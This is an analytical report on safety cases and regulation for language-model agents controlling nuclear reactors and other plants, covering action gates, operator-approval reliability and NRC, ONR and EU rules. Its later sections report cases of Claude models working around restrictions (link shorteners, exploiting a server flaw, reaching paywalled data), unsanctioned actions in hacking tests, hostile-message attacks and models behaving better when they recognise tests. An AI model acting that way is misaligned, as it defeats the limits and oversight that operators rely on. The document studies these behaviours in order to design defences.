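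A language-model agent could cause such traffic as well as be disrupted by it, for instance if it repeats a failed request thousands of times. The link between the gate and the rod drives should therefore be separate from the network the agent uses to gather information. If messages stop arriving, the gate should pass nothing on, and the fallback controller should be able to take over using its own sensors and wiring.

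### Resting the main claim on conventional equipment

Together these points favour a safety case that relies very little on the language model. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology notes that where conventional systems run in parallel with an AI system, the safety claim may rest on them rather than on the AI. He contrasts AI systems that are right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. He would confine the AI system to known inputs and outputs and rely on other equipment to limit the consequences of its failures. But he also asks whether a system is ever fully confined, and whether there will be common causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

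A main claim of this kind could be that no message from the agent can raise power above 110%. The evidence would be the mechanical stops, the measured rod worths, the proof of a short range-checking program and the protection system's record. Most of this evidence would remain valid if the supplier retrained the model. The case would still have to show that the agent cannot change the limits, block the sensors or reach the rods by another route.

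The safety case would still include some claims about the agent, mainly about how often it triggers the other equipment. An operator might claim that the gate rejects fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's commands, and 299 tests without a rejection would be enough to show this with 95% confidence.

### The cost of stopping too often

Frequent intervention has risks of its own. A reactor trip cools metal quickly, takes a large generator off the grid and makes the plant depend on the pumps that remove decay heat. Suppose one trip in a million leads to core damage because that cooling fails. An agent that caused a trip every week would add a core-damage risk of about 1 in 19,000 per year, which is more than the calculated risk from all internal equipment failures together at many existing plants. At a chemical plant, every emergency shutdown also leads to a restart, when temperatures and flows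 are changing and many accidents happen.

Rejections are less serious than trips, but they still cause problems. If the gate blocks a third of all commands, as in Rosenthal's tests, the plant runs on the fallback controller or the last accepted target for much of the time, and the safety case needs evidence that this is safe for hours, not just for the occasional minute. Rapid switching between two controllers can also disturb the process. Operators who see hundreds of unnecessary rejections may ask for wider limits or a bypass.

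A stricter gate can remove much of the reason for having an agent. Alhazmi proposes blocking every intervention when the simulation shows that the plant will stay within its limits without one. In the pilot, on four scenarios with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious version of this rule cut the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. This may be acceptable for a reactor, since conventional control already handles steady operation well. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to monitors that act when they should not. By the same reasoning, a safety case needs estimates of both how often the gate lets a dangerous command through and how often it stops a good one, because tightening the limits usually lowers the first rate and raises the second.

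## Operator approval, hostile messages and unintended actions

An automatic gate checks only for problems its designers thought of, so many proposals for language models in control rooms add a person who must approve each command. The Illinois group behind the rod-command model favours this. A safety case can count approval as a layer of protection only if there is evidence of how often operators stop bad commands, given their available time and workload.

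### How much risk approval removes

Let p be the probability that a proposed command is bad, c the share of proposals that operators properly check, and m the probability that they miss the fault when they do check. If bad proposals look no more suspicious at first glance than good ones, the probability that a proposal is bad and goes through is

p · (1 − c · (1 − m))

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposals is unsafe and operators miss 5% of the unsafe proposals they check. If they check every proposal, they will approve an unsafe one about 1 time in 20,000. If they check half and approve the rest unchecked, the rate is about 1 in 1,900. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake cannot cut the risk more than tenfold by checking nine proposals in ten.

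An operator needs to know a lot to check a proposal properly. In the gate example, the reactor is at 98% power with a target of 100%, and the operator has to know that one step adds about 1.7 points to see that a five-step withdrawal is too much. For any withdrawal, the operator also has to know whether a colleague is diluting the boron and how the reactor ran overnight, which affects the xenon level. People who run a process by hand build up a picture of its state over hours, and some come in before their shift to watch the readings. An operator who looks only when a proposal appears has to rebuild that picture each time.

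That takes time, and the agent uses up some of it. Following NRC guidance, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, treat the time an operator needs as lognormal, a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow responses. If M is the median time needed and T the time available, the chance of being too late is

1 − Φ(ln(T/M) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.28 the recommended spread. Say a check takes 60 seconds at the median and a command expires two minutes after the readings behind it. With the full two minutes, the operator is late 0.7% of the time. If the language model takes 34 seconds to reply, as it did on average in the experiment with real heaters, 86 seconds remain and the figure is about 10%. An operator who is short of time may also approve the command to avoid losing it.

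Workload makes operator approval less reliable during disturbances. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* that operators' workload often varies in kind as well as amount. A disturbance brings alarms, phone calls and procedures, and an agent is also likely to propose the most commands then. Approval rates from quiet periods are therefore poor evidence of how well operators will review commands during a disturbance.

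Over-reliance is a fairly reasonable response to a good agent. If the agent makes ten proposals a day and 1 in 1,000 is bad, a bad one arrives about every 100 days. If five crews share the shifts, each crew meets one roughly every 500 days, after a long run of good proposals. Operators will probably check a smaller share of proposals as the agent improves, which can cancel the improvement. If a new version makes a tenth as many bad proposals and operators check half of all proposals instead of every one, bad commands get through at a rate of 1 in 19,000, slightly worse than before.

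Operators' manual skills also fade without practice. At a plant with five rod movements a day and five crews, each crew makes about 365 movements a year by hand. If the agent takes over this work, the crews will move rods by hand only in training. Today's operators would review the agent with skills they gained before it arrived, but their successors would not have those skills unless the plant scheduled manual work.

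### What experiments with operators have measured

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main laboratory result on degree of automation (DOA). Their group's meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse, and they had been less aware of the situation beforehand. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. The studies included hardly any professional operators in realistic settings.

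In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation leaves operators less able to handle failures. Crews of expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator tested the plant's pressure-relief system using a computerised procedure system, which had a manual version and three degrees of automation. In some runs a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled this no worse, and their measured awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

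Wickens and colleagues object, convincingly, that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. Approving an agent's commands matters most when the aid itself is wrong, which the experiment did not test. They also point out that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may be too few to show a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased. Outside the nuclear industry, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert operators in a realistic simulation at three levels of automation and say that it confirmed some of the laboratory results. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for control rooms. None of this work provides a value of m for a language model's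 proposals.

A second reviewer may add less protection than hoped. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the whole crew at Three Mile Island held to a wrong interpretation for nearly 138 minutes. The operators shared instruments and heard one another's explanations, so their errors were far from independent. An operator who reads the agent's explanation before looking at the plant is in a similar position. To reduce this influence, the operator could write down the expected movement before the screen shows the agent's proposal, although this takes longer.

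*TEAM-SimHRA* used language models to simulate crews of nuclear plant operators. In the Three Mile Island simulation, the crews took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, close to the historical figure, but a supervising program gave them hidden corrections whenever they recovered implausibly early. They passed only 43.5% of the plausibility checks for that accident and 52.6% for Chernobyl. Simulated operators cannot yet replace real ones in a safety case.

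A plant could measure m directly by planting bad proposals in simulator training and counting how many get through. Under the zero-failure bound, crews would have to catch all of 299 planted proposals to support a claim that they miss at most 1 in 100. Eight crews with five bad proposals each give only 40 trials, and a perfect record on those would support only a claim that crews miss at most about 7%. Operators who see five bad proposals in a morning are also more alert than they would be at work. Licensed operators are scarce too, and the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility has run three large experiments partly to work out how to use novices in such research. Novices' miss rates would still have to be compared with those of real crews.

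### How NuHF-Claw estimates the operator's state

NuHF-Claw, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, adjusts how freely an agent can act based on the condition of the person supervising it. One program first identifies the event from 33 plant readings, and another translates the written procedure into a sequence of clicks on the control-room screens. A "cognitive twin" then simulates an operator working through that sequence. It uses ACT-R, an established computer model of human attention, memory and movement, with code that a language model writes for each task. The twin predicts how long the work will take and where the operator may become overloaded or confused. A separate language-model program estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as stress and task complexity.

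A Bayesian network combines these uncertain results into one probability. If the risk is low, the agent may help with minor screen navigation. If the risk is high, the agent may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve each action.

This rule keeps the agent from acting alone, but it relies on the operator's judgement just when the system has estimated that the operator is overloaded. Reducing the number of proposals, calling in a second person or handing over to conventional control would be safer. The program that estimates mistakes may also be too slow, since it needs up to 150 seconds for a complex scenario, longer than the two minutes in the example above.

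The twin also infers the operator's state mainly from the task and clicks. It might not distinguish a rested operator from an exhausted one unless they used the screens differently. Eye tracking and brain recordings are planned for later versions. In the case study, the twin gave one operator the maximum of 100 for mental workload, time pressure and effort, but low scores for physical demand and frustration brought down the average, so the overall score was 55.83. A gate that blocked approvals only when that score exceeded 60 would have let this operator approve commands.

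Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, with one set of shutdown procedures. They say they recruited three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Six fits better with their roughly three hours of data, since each person spent 20 to 40 minutes. They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' cursor movements and that the workload estimates agreed with questionnaires.

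That is modest evidence that the twin can predict how long trained students take over a familiar procedure. The group did not compare performance with and without NuHF-Claw, so the results cannot show that it prevents errors. According to the abstract, the system can constrain unsafe recommendations, but the case study does not report how many unsafe recommendations were made or how many the gate stopped. Trials with working control-room crews are still to come.

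### A rod-command model and a general-purpose agent

The rod-command model outputs only six numbers and cannot open documents or send messages. At worst, the numbers are badly chosen, and a simulator can calculate the consequences.

A general-purpose agent might read shift notes, maintenance requests and suppliers' notices, search the plant's databases, and call programs, known as tools, to send messages, run code or change records. Some of this would be useful. For example, an agent that reads the shift notes could learn that a power channel is out for calibration, information the rod-command model would never receive.

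The extra inputs and tools also create failures that have nothing to do with reactor physics. A language model receives its actual instructions in the same form as any other text, so it may follow an instruction that merely appears in something it reads. It may also act on an outdated note, change a maintenance record that other people rely on, or give the operator a persuasive but false reason to approve something. KOMODO contains no inbox, work orders or colleagues, so even 46,050 perfect runs would not test for any of these failures.

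Hostile messages are even harder to cover with statistics, because an attacker chooses the inputs. In *NRT-Bench*, a simulated control room built by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), hostile messages led teams of language-model operators to lose a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1% of replayed sessions. How much added safeguards helped depended on the model, so a plant that changes its model has to retest even unchanged safeguards.

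Anthropic advises using a tool that fetches web pages only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, because untrusted text could cause the model to leak information (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). A plant agent that read contractors' messages and had access to plant data would also combine untrusted text with sensitive data.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

Some general-purpose agents have exceeded their restrictions without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetching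 tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

We cannot estimate a plant's failure rate from the report. It gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The agents also had internet access and tasks quite unlike reactor control, and an agent without internet access cannot submit an online form.

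Working around a restriction is more relevant, because a plant agent would meet restrictions every day. In the closest parallel, the link-shortening case, Claude used a permitted tool in a way that defeated a limit on that tool. If a gate rejected a rod withdrawal, an agent that could also control boron dilution might use it to get the same rise in power. The report is a strong defeater for the claim that an agent will respect its limits because its instructions tell it to, but not for the claim that the agent has no physical or electronic means of exceeding them.

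More serious behaviour has occurred in tests of hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. A plant would not set up either condition on purpose, so the 21% rate does not apply to plants.

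A much lower figure would be just as misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or fewer than 1 in 100 million. But only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and all four incidents came from hacking tests that the same partner had built. For a plant, the relevant rate is how often the agent takes unauthorised action when its task is blocked and it has a way round the block. Nobody knows how often such situations would arise.

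### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, clean test results overstate how well it will behave in use. Let r be the share of tests it recognises. In the worst case, it never misbehaves in those tests, so n clean tests provide only as much evidence as (1 − r) · n unrecognised ones. If r is 90%, the 2,995 clean tests that would otherwise support a claimed misbehaviour rate of at most 1 in 1,000 are equivalent to about 300, which support only a rate of at most 1 in 100. The share r is also hard to estimate, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

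This weakens evidence about an agent's conduct, such as whether it works around a rejection, more than evidence about its skill, because a model that cannot work out the right rod movement will usually fail in tests too.

An agent that has gone through thousands of simulated manoeuvres could make the opposite mistake and take a live reactor for another simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief does not fully excuse the behaviour. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

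Test designers can remove obvious clues that an agent is being tested, such as sensor readings without noise or a night shift on which nobody writes a note. Shadow operation supplies real data, although an agent might notice that its commands never have an effect. The rod-command model largely avoids this problem because its two input numbers look the same in a test and at a plant.

### What the safety case then has to show

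The safety case should show that the agent has only the permissions its task requires. An agent that proposes rod movements, for example, should not be able to change the gate's limits, the sensor calibrations, the work orders or its own logs. Engineers can check this by attempting each forbidden action from the agent's account and confirming that it fails. The agent's read access should also be limited, because any text it reads could contain instructions that it might follow. A separate model could read documents and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as "channel B out of service: yes".

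Every input should come from an authenticated source. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier's signed notice can still contain an error or come from a stolen account. Authenticated text may therefore inform a proposal, but it should never extend what the agent is allowed to do.

Isolation needs to be tested separately, because the people who set it up can be wrong about it. Besides the accidental internet connection, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models used various misconfigurations in the company's test environments, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The company now runs a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. At a reactor, ending the task also has to start the fallback controller. The operator should recheck the barriers after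 every change to the network, and a one-way link like the one at PUR-1 leaves less to check.

Logs should record what the agent received and proposed, what the gate and the operator decided, and what the equipment did. Approval times can also be used to tell whether operators are checking proposals. If a proper check takes a minute and the median approval comes after five seconds, operators are not checking properly. Somebody also has to search the logs thoroughly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident.

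Operators must be able to run the plant without the agent, and drills can measure whether they can. By the same arithmetic as the 95/95 criterion, if crews regain stable control in time in all of 59 unannounced drills, that would support the claim that at least 95% of takeovers succeed, with 95% confidence. For five crews that is about twelve drills each, and repeated drills with the same crew are not fully independent. In some drills the agent should stop responding, which is easy to notice. In others it should keep producing plausible commands that are slightly wrong, so that the measured takeover time includes the time crews take to notice the problem.

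## What nuclear and infrastructure regulators require

An operator may use an agent only as the law and the plant's licence allow, even with good evidence from tests, gates and drills. Regulators publish guidance, which describes one way to satisfy the law and leaves operators free to justify another. Technical standards are binding only where a regulation, licence or contract adopts them. Nearly all the binding rules that would apply to a language-model agent predate the technology, and nearly everything regulators have written about AI is guidance. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act.

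### Safety importance and autonomy

Nuclear regulators demand more evidence for equipment whose failure would do more harm. British operators sort safety functions into categories from A, the most important, to C, and give the systems that perform them a matching class from 1 to 3. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors that a control system can belong to any class, depending on the scale of the hazard and on which other independent systems do the same job, so an agent does not get a low class just because it is part of a control system. US rules divide equipment more simply into safety-related equipment, which the plant needs in the accidents its designers planned for, and everything else.

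Regulators also consider how autonomous an AI system is. The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 names four levels: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. These criteria suggest a rough ranking of the four roles for a language model, though no regulator has published one.

| Role | Likely safety importance | Requirements that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Low, unless staff act on unchecked answers | Quality assurance, protection of sensitive data |
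| Advising operators | Low to moderate, and higher if the advice justifies running closer to limits | Human factors, operator training |
| Proposing commands | Moderate, depending on how independent the check is | Rules on who may move the controls, rules on plant changes |
| Executing commands | Moderate to high, depending on what else limits the harm | All of these, plus software standards |

### Who may move the rods in the United States

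Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), which applies to existing US plants, only licensed operators, senior operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls. Companion paragraphs require a licensed operator to be at the controls throughout operation, and to know and consent before anyone operates other equipment that may affect reactivity. The regulations define controls as mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level" of the reactor. Control rods clearly meet this definition, but a feedwater pump probably counts as other equipment because it affects power indirectly, by changing the coolant's temperature.

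An agent cannot hold an operator's licence. NRC's *Scope* applies the licensing rules to "any individual" who manipulates the controls, and eCFR requires "a person" to have the licence. Yet automatic rod control has run under the same rules for decades, with an operator who switches it on, watches it and remains responsible. A plant could argue that an agent is just another automatic controller. The NRC might answer that operators cannot predict a language model's next action the way they can predict a conventional control loop's. No public decision is known to settle the question. The plant's case is much easier to make if the agent only proposes commands and a licensed operator moves the rods.

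A newer framework, Part 53, gives advanced reactors more flexibility. The NRC affirmed it on 25 March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing routes, according to *Navigating Nuclear* by the law firm K&L Gates. Part 53 still allows only licensed people to operate the controls, as set out in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. At plants that don't depend on human action to limit an accident, these people are "generally licensed" operators. They qualify on a reactor design instead of a single plant, which another law firm, Pillsbury, compares to pilots qualifying on a type of aircraft.

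Part 53 deals with automation most directly in its terms for load following, in which a plant varies its output with demand on the grid. The rule permits this if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with tighter limits than usual can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation. An automated system may therefore refuse a demand without waiting for a person, and the rule does not specify what kind of program it must run. A conventional action gate would suit that job well, with the agent planning how to meet the demands that the gate accepts.

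In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if immediate action is needed to protect the public, but a senior or generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. An agent that departed from them without that approval would break this rule even if its action was the right one.

Criterion 24 of the NRC's general design criteria, which is also binding, requires the protection system to still meet all its requirements after any single control-system component fails. This would be harder to show if the agent shared a sensor with the protection system.

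### Changing a plant without asking the NRC

A US operator that wants to install an agent has to work out whether it needs approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, it may change the plant described in its safety analysis without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of them matter most for an agent:

- a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the analysis covers;
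- a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions;
- the possibility of a type of accident that the analysis does not cover;
- the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis.

A document-search tool would normally meet none of these, but an agent that executes commands could meet all four, particularly if it can adjust control rods, boron and feedwater in combinations the analysts never considered.

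The frequency criterion alone is demanding. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, treats a frequency increase of up to 10% as minimal. Suppose the analysis assumes that a certain rod-withdrawal fault happens once in ten years. The agent may add one such fault per century. At five commands a day, it issues 182,500 commands per century, so no more than one in 182,500 may cause the fault. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 547,000 tests without a failure, by the zero-failure bound. An operator could avoid most of this testing if a mechanical stop prevented the fault whatever the agent did.

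The NRC has proposed loosening the rule. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which is not binding until the NRC makes it final, would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change their analysis methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating their simulations and quantifying the uncertainty. The first change would be of little use for an agent, because a risk calculation needs a failure rate and nobody has a defensible one for a language model at a plant. The second could be more useful, because the operator would have to document how much its simulator differs from the plant.

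### The NRC's work on AI

So far the NRC's published work on AI consists mostly of plans, research and workshops. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Southwest Research Institute searched the agency's regulatory guides for conflicts with AI and found potential gaps in 71 of them. The guides are not binding, but operators usually follow them because the NRC has already accepted the methods they describe.

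The review sorted the gaps into eight groups. The largest concerns periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides assume a technician does. Another concerns training. If an agent takes over some of the controls, it is unclear whether operators should still train on them, or whether the agent needs a switch that hands control back to a person. The institute judged the guides on safety software adequate for AI within their scope, but thought they might need supplements. It wants designs that actively detect anomalous outputs and inputs far from the training data, and that stop errors from spreading.

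The regulations are less restrictive than the guides, because most require that an action be taken without specifying that a person take it. The rule on manipulating the controls is an exception, and it covers the action a rod-command agent would take.

The agenda in NRC's *AI Workshops* includes a working group on regulatory gaps and a tabletop safety analysis of machine learning. That analysis covers monitoring the condition of equipment, which is a very different task from moving control rods.

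### Britain's two demands on software

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The operator must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator must also meet binding licence conditions, such as Condition 22, which requires it to control modifications to an existing plant. Installing an agent would be one such modification. Inspectors use ONR's guidance to judge compliance, but operators may depart from the guidance if they can justify doing so.

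ONR expects an operator to claim no better than about 3 failures in every 10 demands for a computer-based system, unless the operator has a robust justification. A better claim needs two separate lines of support, production excellence and independent confidence-building. Production excellence means that the developers followed current standards, ran a modern quality-management system and tested every function. Independent confidence-building means that a team with no ties to the supplier checks the finished software completely, preferably by different methods, and also examines the design process and the tests. If the production process has weaknesses, the operator must compensate for them and show that the compensation works.

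ONR asks inspectors to consider applying these demands to control systems as well, when an operator claims that a system fails less than 0.3 times a year (about once in three years). Almost any useful claim about a reactor agent's failure rate would be below that threshold.

ONR also discourages operators from claiming a combined failure probability below about 1 in 10 for several low-integrity computer systems that reduce the risk from the same fault. An operator could not, for example, assign a failure probability of 1 in 10 each to an agent, a second model that reviews it and an advisory display, then multiply these to claim 1 in 1,000.

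Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that ONR commissioned, finds that learned systems have trouble with both demands. Developers of conventional software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can trace one to the parameters of a trained model. Standards for good practice are also young and may soon be outdated. Independent checkers can do little more than test the model from outside, and they cannot assume that it will treat an input between two tested ones as it treated those two. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. It considers the difficulties "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications.

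Adelard argues that AI tasks usually lack a complete specification, because anyone who could write one could probably build a conventional program instead. This argument is weaker for rod commands than for most uses of AI, because "end within 5% of the requested power without crossing these limits" is a specification that a simulator can check. An agent that reads shift notes and decides which of them matter has no comparable specification. But Adelard's point about conventional programs still applies to rod commands, since a conventional controller may well be able to do such a clearly defined job.

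Adelard leaves open the possibility that an operator may be able to justify an AI system under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle if the system removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. This is easy to imagine for a robot that keeps workers away from radiation, but much harder for an agent that would replace a working rod controller.

ONR has explored practical questions in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of image-reading programs that learned from labelled examples and did not change afterwards. One set would look for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other would help characterise and sort nuclear waste. The participants built mock assurance cases around three claims: that the requirements are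 well enough defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them.

The report found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, though ONR stresses that it is not a formal regulatory position. The weld system's target was the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence. A program could meet that target by detecting all 29 defects in a test. The requirement can be this modest because other checks and layers of protection remain, and a controller would need similar protections to qualify for a similarly modest requirement.

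### Joint principles and the first RegLab

The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024, which World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* describes as a set of high-level principles. The paper, which is not binding, covers the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life, and documentation of the assurance case. The regulators warn that staff may second-guess everything an AI system does, or trust it so fully that they stop checking it. They suggest more traditional software as one possible guardrail.

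The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has extended the sandbox idea to seven countries through its International RegLab Project. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, operators, suppliers and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 to consider a hypothetical system that monitors live data from many sensors and flags behaviour outside the expected range. The participants also developed a mock case for safety, security, safeguards (controls against the misuse of nuclear material) and environmental protection, and examined it over two workshops (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

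The agency's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, gives the participants' two main conclusions. The first is that explanations of an AI system's output help, but are not enough on their own where failure would have serious safety consequences, so defence in depth remains essential. The second is that operators need well-governed, representative data, not just a lot of it. The first conclusion is an argument against relying on the written reasons that Lee and colleagues' newer model gives for its commands. The report recommends further work on verification standards and on the practical boundaries of AI use, which suggests that the participants did not yet know where those boundaries lie.

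This exercise reveals little about control. The system was hypothetical, so it had no measured error rate, and it would not move any equipment. If it missed an anomaly, the ordinary alarms and the protection system would still be in place. However, one stated aim comes closer to control. The monitoring was also meant to justify operating nearer to the plant's limits, where a missed anomaly would use up a margin that the plant had already reduced. OECD NEA (2025) listed operational support, the development of safety cases, and cybersecurity as the topics for the next three cycles.

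### Technical standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standards that ONR uses most for nuclear software. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important functions, and IEC 62138 covers software for less important ones. Both are written for software that engineers specify, write and then verify against the specification. The 2006 edition of IEC 60880 contains no method for verifying a trained network. IEC TR 63468, from 2023, discusses AI in nuclear facilities, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements.

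The more general IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. One entry in the 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for software at levels 2 to 4. The entry covers programs that use AI to correct faults, not AI controllers in general, and a developer can still try to justify using a technique that is not recommended. It is therefore not a ban on AI, though people sometimes read it as one. The rest of the standard is a harder obstacle because it calls for traceable requirements and reviewable code.

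The newer documents Adelard lists include ISO/IEC 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies AI partly by how it is used. The most favourable class is for AI that has no effect on a safety function because designers have segregated it and constrained its behaviour. Designers could aim for that class by putting a rod-command agent behind a simple gate and mechanical stops. The operator would then apply IEC 61508, which was written for such equipment, to the gate and the stops.

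In the United States, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, requires nuclear plants to meet IEEE 603, an engineering standard for protection systems. No comparable regulation adopts a standard for language-model controllers.

### Grids, water works and chemical plants

Cybersecurity agencies have given the most direct official advice on language models in control systems. The US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with partners in five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for this equipment. They want people to remain responsible for safety and recommend sending data out of the control network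 to the AI instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it.

A water company would not break the law merely by ignoring this guidance, but it would have to explain why to its regulator after an accident. The guidance does not rule out an agent that proposes settings within limits enforced by other equipment, provided that the agent does not decide what is safe.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether this covers a control agent depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover many control agents. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components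 of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". On that reading, an AI alarm would be high-risk but an agent that runs the plant might not be. Operators would be unwise to rely on this reading, because it gives such an odd result.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure systems, the provider generally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. A plant operator that turned a general-purpose model into a high-risk control agent could become the provider and take on these duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes infrastructure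 systems. Nuclear licensing law also applies, and complying with the Act would not show that a reactor is safe.

Older industrial rules also apply regardless of the technology. Federal process-safety rules require US chemical plants that handle large amounts of hazardous substances to assess the safety effects of a change before making it. Replacing a control program with a language-model agent would be such a change.

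### The dispute over haste

The rules are changing quickly, partly because AI companies want nuclear power for their data centres. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, that this demand is weakening nuclear safety. They write that the industry has asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In their view, governments are trying to close that gap by lowering the standard of review.

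Guerra and Khlaaf's main evidence is a series of US executive actions. A February 2025 order gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking, which had been independent. A May 2025 order set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, whether or not the design has a safety record. It also required the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and the practice of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. A separate programme lets the Department of Energy authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, because writing a safety case is meant to make people reason about the plant.

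The NRC says its proposed rule draws on "decades of combined experience" and review by its own technical experts. The agency wants safety assessments to focus on credible, realistic risks, and it estimates that the rule would save a net $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce examined whether simpler regulation could cut costs and delays, and in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations in the taskforce's final report.

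A stronger argument for reform than cost is that slow licensing can itself do harm if coal or gas plants run for longer in the meantime, and that documenting trivial risks leaves engineers less time for serious ones. ONR decided to shorten its own safety-case guidance because of a similar concern. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that nuclear power could speed decarbonisation, but doubt that rushed projects for private data centres would justify the added risk.

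The NRC's account gives both sides some support. The agency concedes that some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" until the order prompted them, which fits the charge of political pressure. But pressure doesn't make a change unsafe, and in 2019, well before the present demand from data centres, Congress had told the NRC to write a framework like Part 53. Guerra and Khlaaf show convincingly that the regulator has lost some independence and time. They don't identify a reactor that the NRC approved wrongly as a result, although such mistakes could take many years to discover.

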